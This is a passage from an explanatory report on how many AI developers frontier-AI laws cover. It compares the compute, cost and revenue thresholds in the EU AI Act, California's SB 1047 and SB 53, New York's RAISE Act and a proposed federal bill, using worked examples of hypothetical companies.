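# How many developers frontier AI thresholds actually cover

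## The claim and the measures it rests on

Frontier AI laws place safety duties only on the developers of the most powerful AI models. The European Union's AI Act has a stricter tier for models that may pose what it calls systemic risk. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. A second bill, SB 53, passed in 2025 and became law. New York has its RAISE Act, and Illinois has since enacted a similar law, as John Bailey describes in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The duties differ but typically include publishing a safety plan and reporting serious incidents. These laws distinguish powerful models from ordinary ones by an amount of computation, a sum of money, or both.

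Critics say AI safety rules protect large firms. They argue that a company with billions in revenue can easily afford the lawyers, testing and paperwork that compliance requires, while a small developer may give up or move away, leaving AI in the hands of a few big companies. This is usually called regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the firms it was supposed to restrain. Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), called SB 1047 "blatant regulatory capture" in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), an interview his firm published. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports a post in which David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, blamed the AI company Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

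Defenders reply that small developers have nothing to comply with because the rules apply only above thresholds that few firms cross. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both Californian bills, told a16z and the startup investor Y Combinator that SB 1047 would reach "only large labs, not startups". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described SB 53 as "only applying to the very largest AI companies" in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). The academic paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a compute threshold keeps the burden on the industry low because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so once or twice a year.

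Both sides have a stake in the debate. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, and Anthropic is one of the large developers; Amodei writes that his company proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for smaller firms. But Fortune (2024) listed much of Big Tech among the critics of SB 1047, alongside startups, investors and open-source groups, which counts against the idea that the big firms wanted the bill.

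The argument has since moved to federal law. In October 2026 Sacks attacked a draft bill by Anthropic that sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. He predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The leading models now take about 10^27 operations to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). On November 30 Sacks argued that smaller firms would therefore bear costs that richer ones could absorb more easily.

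The reply is a claim about quantities, so one can check it whatever one thinks of regulatory capture in general. Checking it requires knowing what the thresholds measure.

### Training compute

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it does well on its training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, which hides how far apart they are. For example, 10^26 is ten times 10^25. Midha compares training FLOP to the steel in a car, which roughly indicates the car's size but is a poor guide to what it can do.

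The figure is a total number of operations, but people confuse it with a speed. Midha's interviewer gave SB 1047's threshold as 10^26 operations *per second* and suggested that the bill would have covered an Apple Macintosh G4 from the 1990s. A G4 could do roughly a billion operations a second, so it would need about three billion years to reach the threshold.

For language models a simple rule gives the total:

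training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word. To process one token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, treats this rule as the standard approximation and uses it to compare open models. The rule also fits a worked example from the European Commission, reported by the trade news site PPC Land, in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

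Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a good test case, because Meta published the inputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure for Llama 3.1 405B. It is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the Californian threshold of 10^26, so the model counts as a frontier model under the EU threshold but not under the Californian one.

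Parameter count alone does not determine whether a model crosses a threshold. A model of the same size would have stayed below the EU line with 4 trillion training tokens, and would have needed about 41 trillion to reach California's. Total parameter count is an even worse guide for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. *UberWeb* counts only those active parameters. By that method, a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, trained on 30 trillion tokens would use 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU line. Counting all trillion parameters would give 1.8 × 10^26 and wrongly put the model above both lines.

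The calculation for Llama covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can cross its threshold after pre-training has finished. None of the thresholds counts computation used to run a finished model, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out, although letting a model work longer on a question can make it more capable.

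### Lines in compute, in cost and in revenue

A compute threshold is based on how much arithmetic went into training a model. Its main attraction is that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and so knows in advance whether the law will apply. Outsiders who operate or monitor the data centers can sometimes check it too. But compute is a crude measure of danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group of experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom convened after his veto, recommends against using training compute alone, partly because better algorithms keep changing what a given amount can achieve. It describes compute as an easy first filter for finding developers who may deserve a closer look, and LawAI, a legal research institute, takes much the same view.

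A cost threshold is based on the cost of a training run, but which expenses count can be unclear. Midha asked whether SB 1047's $100 million included researchers' salaries, data, human feedback and failed earlier runs. The amended bill, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Guide to SB 1047*, counted only the cost of compute at average cloud prices when training began, as reasonably assessed by the developer. Under this definition, a cost threshold is a compute threshold that changes with the price of computing. When prices fall, $100 million buys more operations, so a model has to be larger to cross the threshold.

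A revenue threshold measures the company instead of the model. SB 53 sets it at more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of the company's affiliates. A revenue test is the most direct way to spare small businesses, and an analysis for the California State Assembly says legislators added it to the compute test to avoid overburdening smaller startups. It would work badly alone, because general measures of company size can miss small firms with very influential models, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and can catch huge companies in other industries that are only trying out AI, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns.

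Most of the laws and proposals therefore combine thresholds, and the number of developers covered depends on whether "and" or "or" joins them. With "and", a developer must meet both thresholds, so adding one can remove developers from coverage but never add any. If ten firms meet the compute threshold and five thousand meet the revenue threshold, the law covers at most ten. The same two thresholds joined by "or" would cover at least five thousand, because meeting either is enough.

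| Rule | Test | Does Llama 3.1 405B pass the compute part? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | Compute above 10^25 | Yes |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Compute above 10^26 **and** training cost above $100 million | No |
| SB 53, lighter duties | Compute above 10^26 | No |
| SB 53, full duties | Compute above 10^26 **and** company revenue above $500 million | No |
| Anthropic's federal proposal | Compute above 10^25 **and** either AI revenue above $500 million **or** AI research spending above $1 billion | Yes |

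SB 1047 required a model to pass both a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a cost threshold of $100 million, so the stricter of the two determined which models were covered. Which one is stricter can change. thezvi was very confident that by January 2027 a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost less than $100 million. In that case the compute threshold would have excluded no additional models, since any model expensive enough to meet the cost threshold would already have passed it.

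The last row of the table bears on Sacks's complaint. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a compute threshold far below today's leading models, but a startup that crossed it would have no duties until it also earned $500 million a year from AI or spent $1 billion a year on AI research. The hundredfold gap means that many more models would pass the compute test, but it doesn't by itself show that many more companies would have duties. The spending test brings in richly funded laboratories with no sales, which a revenue test alone would miss.

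### Models, developers and tiers

People who say that a law covers "only a handful" may be counting models above a threshold, developers who have trained such models, developers with light duties, or developers with full duties. These counts can differ several-fold, so readers can't interpret the claim without knowing which one it refers to.

A count of finished models is always at least as large as a count of the developers that made them. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP in a list that runs to mid-2025, though many of the compute figures are estimates. Twelve companies made those models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. A critic of the EU's threshold could use this list to say that it already covered 33 models, while a defender could use the same list to say that it covered only 12 companies.

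The number of models above a threshold depends on what counts as one model. Meta's paper lists ten Llama 3 and 3.1 models in three sizes. Only the largest size took more than 10^25 FLOP to train; the 70-billion-parameter size took about 6.3 × 10^24. The largest size has a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions, which Epoch AI counts as one model. Meta's ten releases therefore add one model and one developer to a count at the EU threshold, and nothing to a count at California's.

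Counting finished models can also understate how many developers have legal duties. In July 2024 Wiener wrote that no publicly released model had reached 10^26 FLOP, so a count of released models under SB 1047 would have been zero, though he clearly expected the bill to cover the large labs. According to definitions posted by the California Department of Technology, SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer once it has begun to train a model above that line, so the company can have legal duties before it has anything to release.

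SB 53 splits developers into two tiers. Every frontier developer has some obligations, such as reporting critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must also publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was before the legislature, according to a later analysis for the California State Assembly (2025), so earlier counts of "large developers" cover a different group of companies.

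Amodei's version of the reply blurs the two tiers by describing SB 53 as exempting any company with revenue below $500 million. Companies below that threshold don't have to publish a framework, but they still have the lighter duties once they start a large enough training run. AI startups that have raised a lot of money but not yet earned much are the most likely to be in this position.

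## Who is covered under the California and New York texts

A startup that has raised a lot of money but earned little may have full duties, light duties or none, depending on the law and the draft. California and New York legislators rewrote their tests for who is covered several times between early 2024 and early 2026, and people still quote outdated versions.

Two hypothetical companies make the drafts easier to compare. The first is a startup with revenue of $60 million a year that has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of $150 million. The second is a conglomerate with revenue of $10 billion that trained a model with the same number of operations later, after prices had fallen, for $80 million in compute. Both models exceed 10^26 operations, the compute threshold in all the California and New York texts. The tests based on money give different results for the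 two companies, and under several texts the startup has the heavier duties.

### SB 1047: two tests and a single tier

SB 1047 had no revenue test and no lighter tier, so all of its duties for developers applied to any developer above its thresholds. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of a late text in an online archive of AI laws, defines a "covered model" as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a compute cost above $100 million. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million of compute. The startup would have had to comply, but the conglomerate would not, because it paid too little for its compute.

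Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a safety protocol. A company could therefore come under the bill just by planning a large enough training run.

SB 1047 would also have put duties on operators of large computing clusters, even if they trained no models themselves. When a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator would have had to check the customer's identity and business purpose and assess whether the customer meant to train one. The duties applied to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations take a million seconds, or about 12 days. Counting only AI labs therefore understates how many companies the bill would have reached.

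Early drafts relied much more on the developer's own judgment. One version required a developer to assess whether it could make a "positive safety determination" about a covered model, according to a summary by the California Legislature. The marked changes in the Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a print from that spring, make this step optional. Another draft let developers decide before training whether a model qualified for a "limited duty exemption", according to a further summary by the Legislature. In June 2024 an Assembly committee proposed removing the exemption, and the late text has none, so whether a developer had to comply depended only on the numerical thresholds.

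The same committee added a power to change the compute threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing, explains why. The most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of the bill's threshold compute. The committee's staff thought that better data and model designs might one day make a 10^25 model capable of causing mass casualties, which would call for a lower threshold. They also thought that 10^26 models might turn out to be harmless, in which case a fixed threshold could overwhelm the regulator with models not worth testing.

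Under the committee's version, a new Frontier Model Division could change the compute threshold by regulation from 2027. The later text gives that power to California's Government Operations Agency and requires a Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's regulations. If the agency adopted no regulations, the threshold would remain 10^26.

Neither body could change the $100 million. The committee's staff wrote that only new legislation could do so, and the late text allows just one automatic change, a yearly adjustment for inflation. Since a model had to pass both tests, the fixed dollar figure limited what the agency could do with the other one:

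smallest covered model = the larger of (the agency's compute threshold) and (the operations that $100 million buys)

If 10^26 operations cost $200 million, then $100 million buys 5 × 10^25. In that case, the agency could have lowered its threshold to cover models trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, but nothing smaller. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million or less, lowering the threshold would have added no developers. Raising it far enough would have exempted developers whatever the price of compute.

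So the committee had good reason to tell worried developers that no regulator could extend the main test to cheap models. The staff also saw a drawback: the Legislature would have to act if the cost of a 10^26 run fell below $100 million and such models proved dangerous.

### SB 53: from one tier to two

SB 53 dropped the cost test. Its July 8, 2025 version defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Both invented companies would have had full duties under this version.

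That changed about a week later. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, records that Wiener agreed to add a revenue threshold of $100 million, a figure Anthropic had used in its transparency proposal nine days earlier. The threshold exempted the startup, with its $60 million in revenue, from all duties but left the conglomerate's duties unchanged.

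In September Wiener amended the bill again. A second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) for the hearing on September 11, lists the changes as ways of narrowing the bill to meet opposition. Four of them affect who has duties and for which models:

- The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Frontier developers with less revenue than that got a short list of duties of their own.
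- The bill stopped applying to a large developer's smaller models, those below the compute threshold.
- The Attorney General lost the power to redefine who counts as a large developer.

"Narrowing" is a fair description for a company with a 10^26 model and $300 million in revenue, which moved from full duties to light ones. The startup, however, went from no duties to a few. The September amendments reduced the number of developers with full duties or left it unchanged, while the number with any duties stayed the same or grew.

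AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which took effect in January 2026. The whistleblower provisions below come from the September analysis. The duties divide as follows.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish a report giving the developer's website, a way to make contact, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under the safety framework |
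| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow one; review it yearly; publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Nothing further |
| Models in use inside the company | None | Send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
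| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Make none about compliance with the framework |
| Staff who work on safety risks | Do not retaliate against those who report serious dangers or violations | Provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported |

The lower tier's release report is similar to the model card that developers usually publish with a new model, and SB 53 accepts a model card that contains the same items. Incident reporting could be more demanding, but the definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (its parameters) counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. So the startup is covered, but the lower tier requires little extra work from it unless something goes badly wrong.

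Revenue from any line of business counts, as does the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. A small lab that belongs to a large retailer is therefore a large frontier developer as soon as it starts a big enough training run. The revenue of an investor without control doesn't count, however much it has invested. The test uses the previous year's revenue, so a frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes a large frontier developer in 2027. A company can lose the "large" status if its revenue falls, but it has no obvious way to stop being a frontier developer, because the definition covers any company that "has trained" a frontier model.

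### Who can change California's definitions

The July version of SB 53 directed the Attorney General to update the definition of a large developer by January 2027 and every year after. The new definition could have used measures other than compute and revenue, such as a model's capabilities. But the Attorney General could not use regulation to add developers with fewer resources or ones well behind the frontier, a limit that bears directly on the dispute over startups. If the Attorney General concluded that such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the only option was to send the Legislature a proposal.

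As enacted, SB 53 gives no official the power to extend it to smaller firms or to correct its thresholds if technology makes them obsolete. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year and recommend changes, but the Legislature decides whether to make them.

The department's instructions are in tension. It must aim the definitions at models and developers that are actually at the frontier, which favors raising the compute threshold as training runs grow. It must also prefer tests that a developer can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. Compute works well as a test before training and is fairly easy for outsiders to verify. Nobody can run a test of a model's abilities until the model exists, but the committee's September analysis expressly leaves the department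 free to recommend such tests.

The California Department of Technology accepted comments on each of the three definitions through an online form until June 1, 2026, and reserved the right to publish all comments under the senders' names. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, showed no filing as of August 2026.

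California legislators based the exemption for small firms on the models of 2025, and they seem to have expected to revisit it. In the findings that open SB 53, they wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but added that models from such companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need more legislation.

### The original RAISE Act and its distillation route

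New York started from SB 1047's two tests. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in March 2025, defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute. It also counted models produced from such a model by "knowledge distillation".

Distillation means using a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one that can do much the same things. A company might have a frontier model answer millions of questions, then train a small model to reproduce the answers. This can take a fraction of the compute used to train the large model, so a threshold based only on compute misses the small one. New York's definition covered distilled models no matter how little compute their training took.

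As introduced, the bill set no minimum cost for a distilled model. Only a "large developer" had continuing duties, and to be one a company had to have trained at least one frontier model costing more than $5 million and spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The $5 million test had almost no effect, because any frontier model that wasn't distilled had already cost more than $100 million. The test could matter only to a company whose frontier models were all distilled.

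Senate bill 6953-B, the version that both houses passed, moved the figure to the test for distilled models, where it is more useful. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a distilled model counts as a frontier model only if its own compute cost more than $5 million. A large developer is anyone who has trained at least one frontier model, distilled or not, and has spent more than $100 million in total on training such models.

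The $5 million threshold for distilled models would seldom have imposed safety duties on startups, because the Act placed those duties only on large developers. A startup that spent $6 million distilling a model from a frontier model would have had a frontier model in the legal sense, but it would have had to make 17 such models before its total passed $100 million and it became a large developer. The distillation route mattered much more for companies already above that line, so it added many more models than developers. A large developer that distilled a small, cheap version of its flagship model would have needed a safety protocol and safeguards for the small model too, provided the compute cost more than $5 million.

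The introduced and passed versions of the RAISE Act are easy to confuse. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the original law as covering developers that spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. That test comes from the introduced bill. In the text that passed, the $5 million figure is part of the definition of a distilled model, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows. California's committee made a similar mistake in July 2025 when it said the RAISE Act included annual outside audits, which the introduced bill required but 6953-B does not.

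Other changes before passage also reduced the Act's reach. The introduced bill counted all the compute "used in training a model", while the passed version counted only the final training run, excluding failed attempts and earlier experiments. The introduced bill also required a company to write and publish a safety protocol before training the model that would make it a large developer. The passed version removed this requirement, so a company doing its first big run had no duties until it had finished training and was about to deploy.

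A company that had trained nothing could have been covered, because if a developer sold all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none, the buyer became the large developer. The Act did not authorize any agency to revise these definitions, and it had no adjustment for inflation.

### The 2026 amendment

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025. Loring (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, explains that the text she signed still used compute cost, but that legislative leaders had agreed with her to replace it with a revenue test of $500 million. They did so through a "chapter amendment", a bill that alters a newly signed law. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that Hochul has signed the amendment as the final version. The final version takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the compute-cost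 tests will never apply to anyone.

The amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the whole article and replaces it with definitions that match California's almost word for word. It keeps the compute threshold of 10^26, drops the cost test and the distillation route, and adopts California's two tiers with the same $500 million revenue threshold.

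Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says that the amendment narrows the class of developers with additional obligations. That is true for the invented startup, whose $150 million training run would have made it a large developer under the old text but whose $60 million in revenue now puts it in the lighter tier. But the conglomerate goes from no duties to full duties, because its $80 million run fell short of the old cost test and its revenue easily meets the new revenue test. The amendment also covers companies that are still training their first frontier model, which the text Hochul signed did not cover. The total number of covered developers could fall or rise depending on which kind of company is more common, which can't be determined from the definitions alone.

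Under New York's lighter tier, every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. But the Attorney General can seek penalties only from large frontier developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A smaller developer that failed to report an incident would be breaking the law but would not face that fine.

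Large developers have obligations in New York that California does not impose. They must file a disclosure statement naming their major owners, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the state's cost of administering the law. The fewer companies in the tier, the larger each one's share. A new office within the Department of Financial Services will publish a list of the large developers that have filed. The list should eventually replace some of the current estimates with an official count, but it will leave out developers in the lighter tier.

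The new office can write rules to carry out the law, and it may consider additional reporting requirements. The text does not expressly authorize it to change the compute or revenue thresholds. Starting in January 2028, the office must report every year to the governor and legislative leaders, including any changes to the law it recommends. In New York, as in California, officials advise on the definitions and the legislature decides whether to change them.

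The Act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a developer could not avoid it just by moving its head office elsewhere. Companies that only use or build on other firms' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and universities in the state are exempt for academic research.

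### The versions side by side

The table leaves out SB 1047's fine-tuning route. "Startup" and "conglomerate" are the two invented companies.

| Version | Test for full duties | Startup | Conglomerate | Who could change the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 committee version | Model above 10^26 **and** compute cost above $100 million | Full | None | Frontier Model Division from 2027, compute only |
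| SB 1047, late 2024 text (vetoed) | Same | Full | None | Government Operations Agency from 2027, compute only |
| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | Model above 10^26 | Full | Full | Attorney General from 2027 |
| SB 53, July 2025 committee amendments | Model above 10^26 **and** revenue above $100 million | None | Full | Attorney General from 2027, but not to add poorer developers |
| SB 53 as enacted | Model above 10^26 **and** revenue above $500 million | Light | Full | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
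| RAISE Act as introduced, March 2025 | A frontier model (above 10^26 **and** $100 million, **or** distilled from one) costing above $5 million, **and** total spending above $100 million | Full | None | Legislature |
| RAISE Act as passed, 2025 | A frontier model (above 10^26 **and** $100 million, **or** distilled from one for more than $5 million) **and** total spending above $100 million | Full | None | Legislature |
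| RAISE Act as amended, in effect from January 1, 2027 | Model above 10^26 **and** revenue above $500 million | Light | Full | Legislature, with yearly advice from the new office from 2028 |

Anthropic's federal proposal, which has a compute threshold of 10^25, counts only revenue from AI. If no more than $500 million of the conglomerate's $10 billion came from AI, it would have duties only if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A federal law could also affect California's thresholds, because SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that fits the state law's purposes. A federal threshold of 10^25 would give the department a reason to recommend cutting California's compute threshold to a tenth of its current level. However, the department is also instructed to aim at the frontier, which would be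 a reason not to recommend the cut, and the Legislature would have to vote on any change.

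## Who is covered under the EU systemic-risk tier

The European Union already uses the compute threshold that Anthropic has proposed for American federal law, 10^25 operations, but without a revenue or spending test. A company with no income can therefore be subject to all the duties of the AI Act's systemic-risk tier. The threshold is also a tenth of the one in California and New York. Going by the thresholds alone, the claim that frontier rules don't affect startups is weaker in Europe than in either state. But a provider can try to argue that its model doesn't belong in the EU tier, which the California and New York laws don't allow for their own rules.

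### How a model enters the tier

The tier covers general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". *Article 51*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of the Act's classification rule, includes the definition. The risk must come from the model's "high-impact capabilities" and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

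The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explains in its Q&A on the Act that high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the leading models improve, so a model that met it in 2024 may be far behind them by the end of 2026.

The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the consolidated text as of July 27, 2026, requires "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, for judging whether a model has high-impact capabilities. It names no benchmark or passing score, so in practice classification depends mostly on training compute. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if it took more than 10^25 operations to train.

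The threshold mainly determines who has to make the case about a model's status. The provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP must persuade the Commission that it doesn't belong in the tier, while the Commission must decide that a model below the threshold does. Read literally, Article 51 would also include a smaller model automatically if its capabilities matched those of the best models, which could matter for a very efficient developer. But the Commission doesn't expect providers below the threshold to notify it or comply with the safety duties unless it has designated their model.

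Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model stayed below the EU threshold, but a similar model trained on 60% more data would have crossed it. A model's compute total includes later training by the same provider, as well as the compute that provider uses to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. It excludes the compute used to train the model that generated the data. If a company uses a 400-billion-parameter model to write a trillion tokens and then trains a smaller model on them, writing the tokens takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10^23 operations. That adds 8% of the threshold to the smaller model's total, while the large model's own training, perhaps 4 × 10^25 operations, adds nothing. Distillation can therefore keep a capable model below the EU threshold, whereas the RAISE Act's original text covered some distilled models regardless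 of their compute.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Companies have to reserve computing power for a large training run well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts. The two weeks can therefore end before the model is finished. The Commission can also designate a model that it discovers by other means, so a provider cannot avoid the tier by failing to notify.

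### How a provider can argue its way out

A provider may argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of the model's specific characteristics. The Commission must reject arguments it finds insufficiently substantiated, and the model then stays in the tier.

The Commission's answers describe broader grounds for rebuttal than that wording suggests. A provider may offer evidence that its model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. Systemic risk by definition comes from high-impact capabilities, so a model without them can't present it. A model just above the EU threshold was trained with only about a hundredth of the compute used for today's leading models. A startup whose model trails the leaders on every serious benchmark seems to have a good case, and its case should improve as the leaders pull ahead. However,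 the Commission gives no example of a successful rebuttal, so it is hard to tell how much this helps providers.

Even if its rebuttal succeeded, the startup would still have to do some of the work. The tier's duties apply from the moment the model meets the test until the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, and the provider needs evaluations good enough to convince it. Safeguards generally don't help, because the model has to be free of systemic risk even without them. The Commission can also set conditions for reassessing the model later, so an exemption may not be permanent.

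### How the Commission can bring in smaller models

The Commission can designate a model that falls below 10^25 FLOP of training compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of evaluations, and how many people and companies use the model. In its answers, the Commission singles out a model's autonomy and its use of tools as factors that can be decisive. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A young company with a cheap but popular model could meet that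 criterion, though the Commission has to consider the others too.

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation no sooner than six months after it, and must give new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

Because the Commission can designate models below the threshold, developers of those models have no guarantee of staying outside the tier. Designation also lets the Commission add a dangerous small model to the tier without lowering the threshold for everyone, a power that no official has in California or New York.

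The Commission must publish and update a list of the models in the tier, while protecting trade secrets. That list would be the best evidence of whom the tier covers. Claims that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has already published it remain unproved. The Commission's pages on Articles 51 and 52 describe the duty to publish but name no models. The office does seem to have a working view of who belongs in the tier. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on August 24, 2026, and asked those with systemic-risk models additional questions.

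### The effect of having no revenue test

The startup and the conglomerate from the American comparison have the same duties in the EU if they offer their models there, since both models are far above the EU threshold. Two smaller hypothetical companies show who else the EU's lower threshold covers.

| Company | SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027 | EU AI Act, before any rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Conglomerate: 2 × 10^26, revenue of $10 billion | Full duties | Systemic-risk tier |
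| Startup: 2 × 10^26, revenue of $60 million | Light duties | Systemic-risk tier |
| New lab: 3 × 10^25, no revenue | None | Systemic-risk tier |
| Small developer: 5 × 10^23, revenue of $5 million | None | General-purpose duties only |

The new lab is the most awkward case for defenders of the EU rules because it has no duties in California or New York, but in Europe it starts with the same legal obligations as the world's largest developers. Training a model of that size takes a lot of money, so the lab can't be a tiny business, but all of that money can come from investors.

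Company size does affect the maximum fine, which is a larger share of revenue for the startup than for the conglomerate. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. Under Article 101 of the Act, the limit is the higher of the two amounts. That is $300 million for the conglomerate, or 3% of its revenue, and €15 million for the startup, or roughly a quarter of its revenue. The Commission doesn't have to fine the startup that much, but New York's Attorney General can't seek penalties from a company of its size at all.

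### The wider class above 10^23

The systemic-risk tier sits above the much wider class of general-purpose AI models. The Act defines these models by their ability to perform many distinct tasks and sets no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

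The compute threshold for general-purpose models is a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold and a thousandth of California's. The Commission associates it with models of about one billion parameters trained on large datasets, but the 3.8-billion-parameter model in its worked example falls just below it. A model above the threshold may be too specialized to count as general-purpose, and a versatile model below it may still count. Because the systemic-risk tier is a subset of the general-purpose class, a model that only forecasts the weather should fall outside both, however much compute its training took.

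The duties in the wider class mostly concern documentation:

- Keep technical documentation for the AI Office.
- Give companies that build on the model the information they need.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the training content.
- Appoint a representative in the EU if the provider is based elsewhere.

Providers in the systemic-risk tier must do all of this and also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and protect both the model and the computers it runs on against theft and intrusion. Open-source providers are exempt from some of the documentation in the wider class, but not in the systemic-risk tier.

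There are many providers of general-purpose models, but most of them may have only the documentation duties. The Commission describes the safety chapter of its code of practice as relevant only to a "limited number of providers".

### Models that a company keeps for itself

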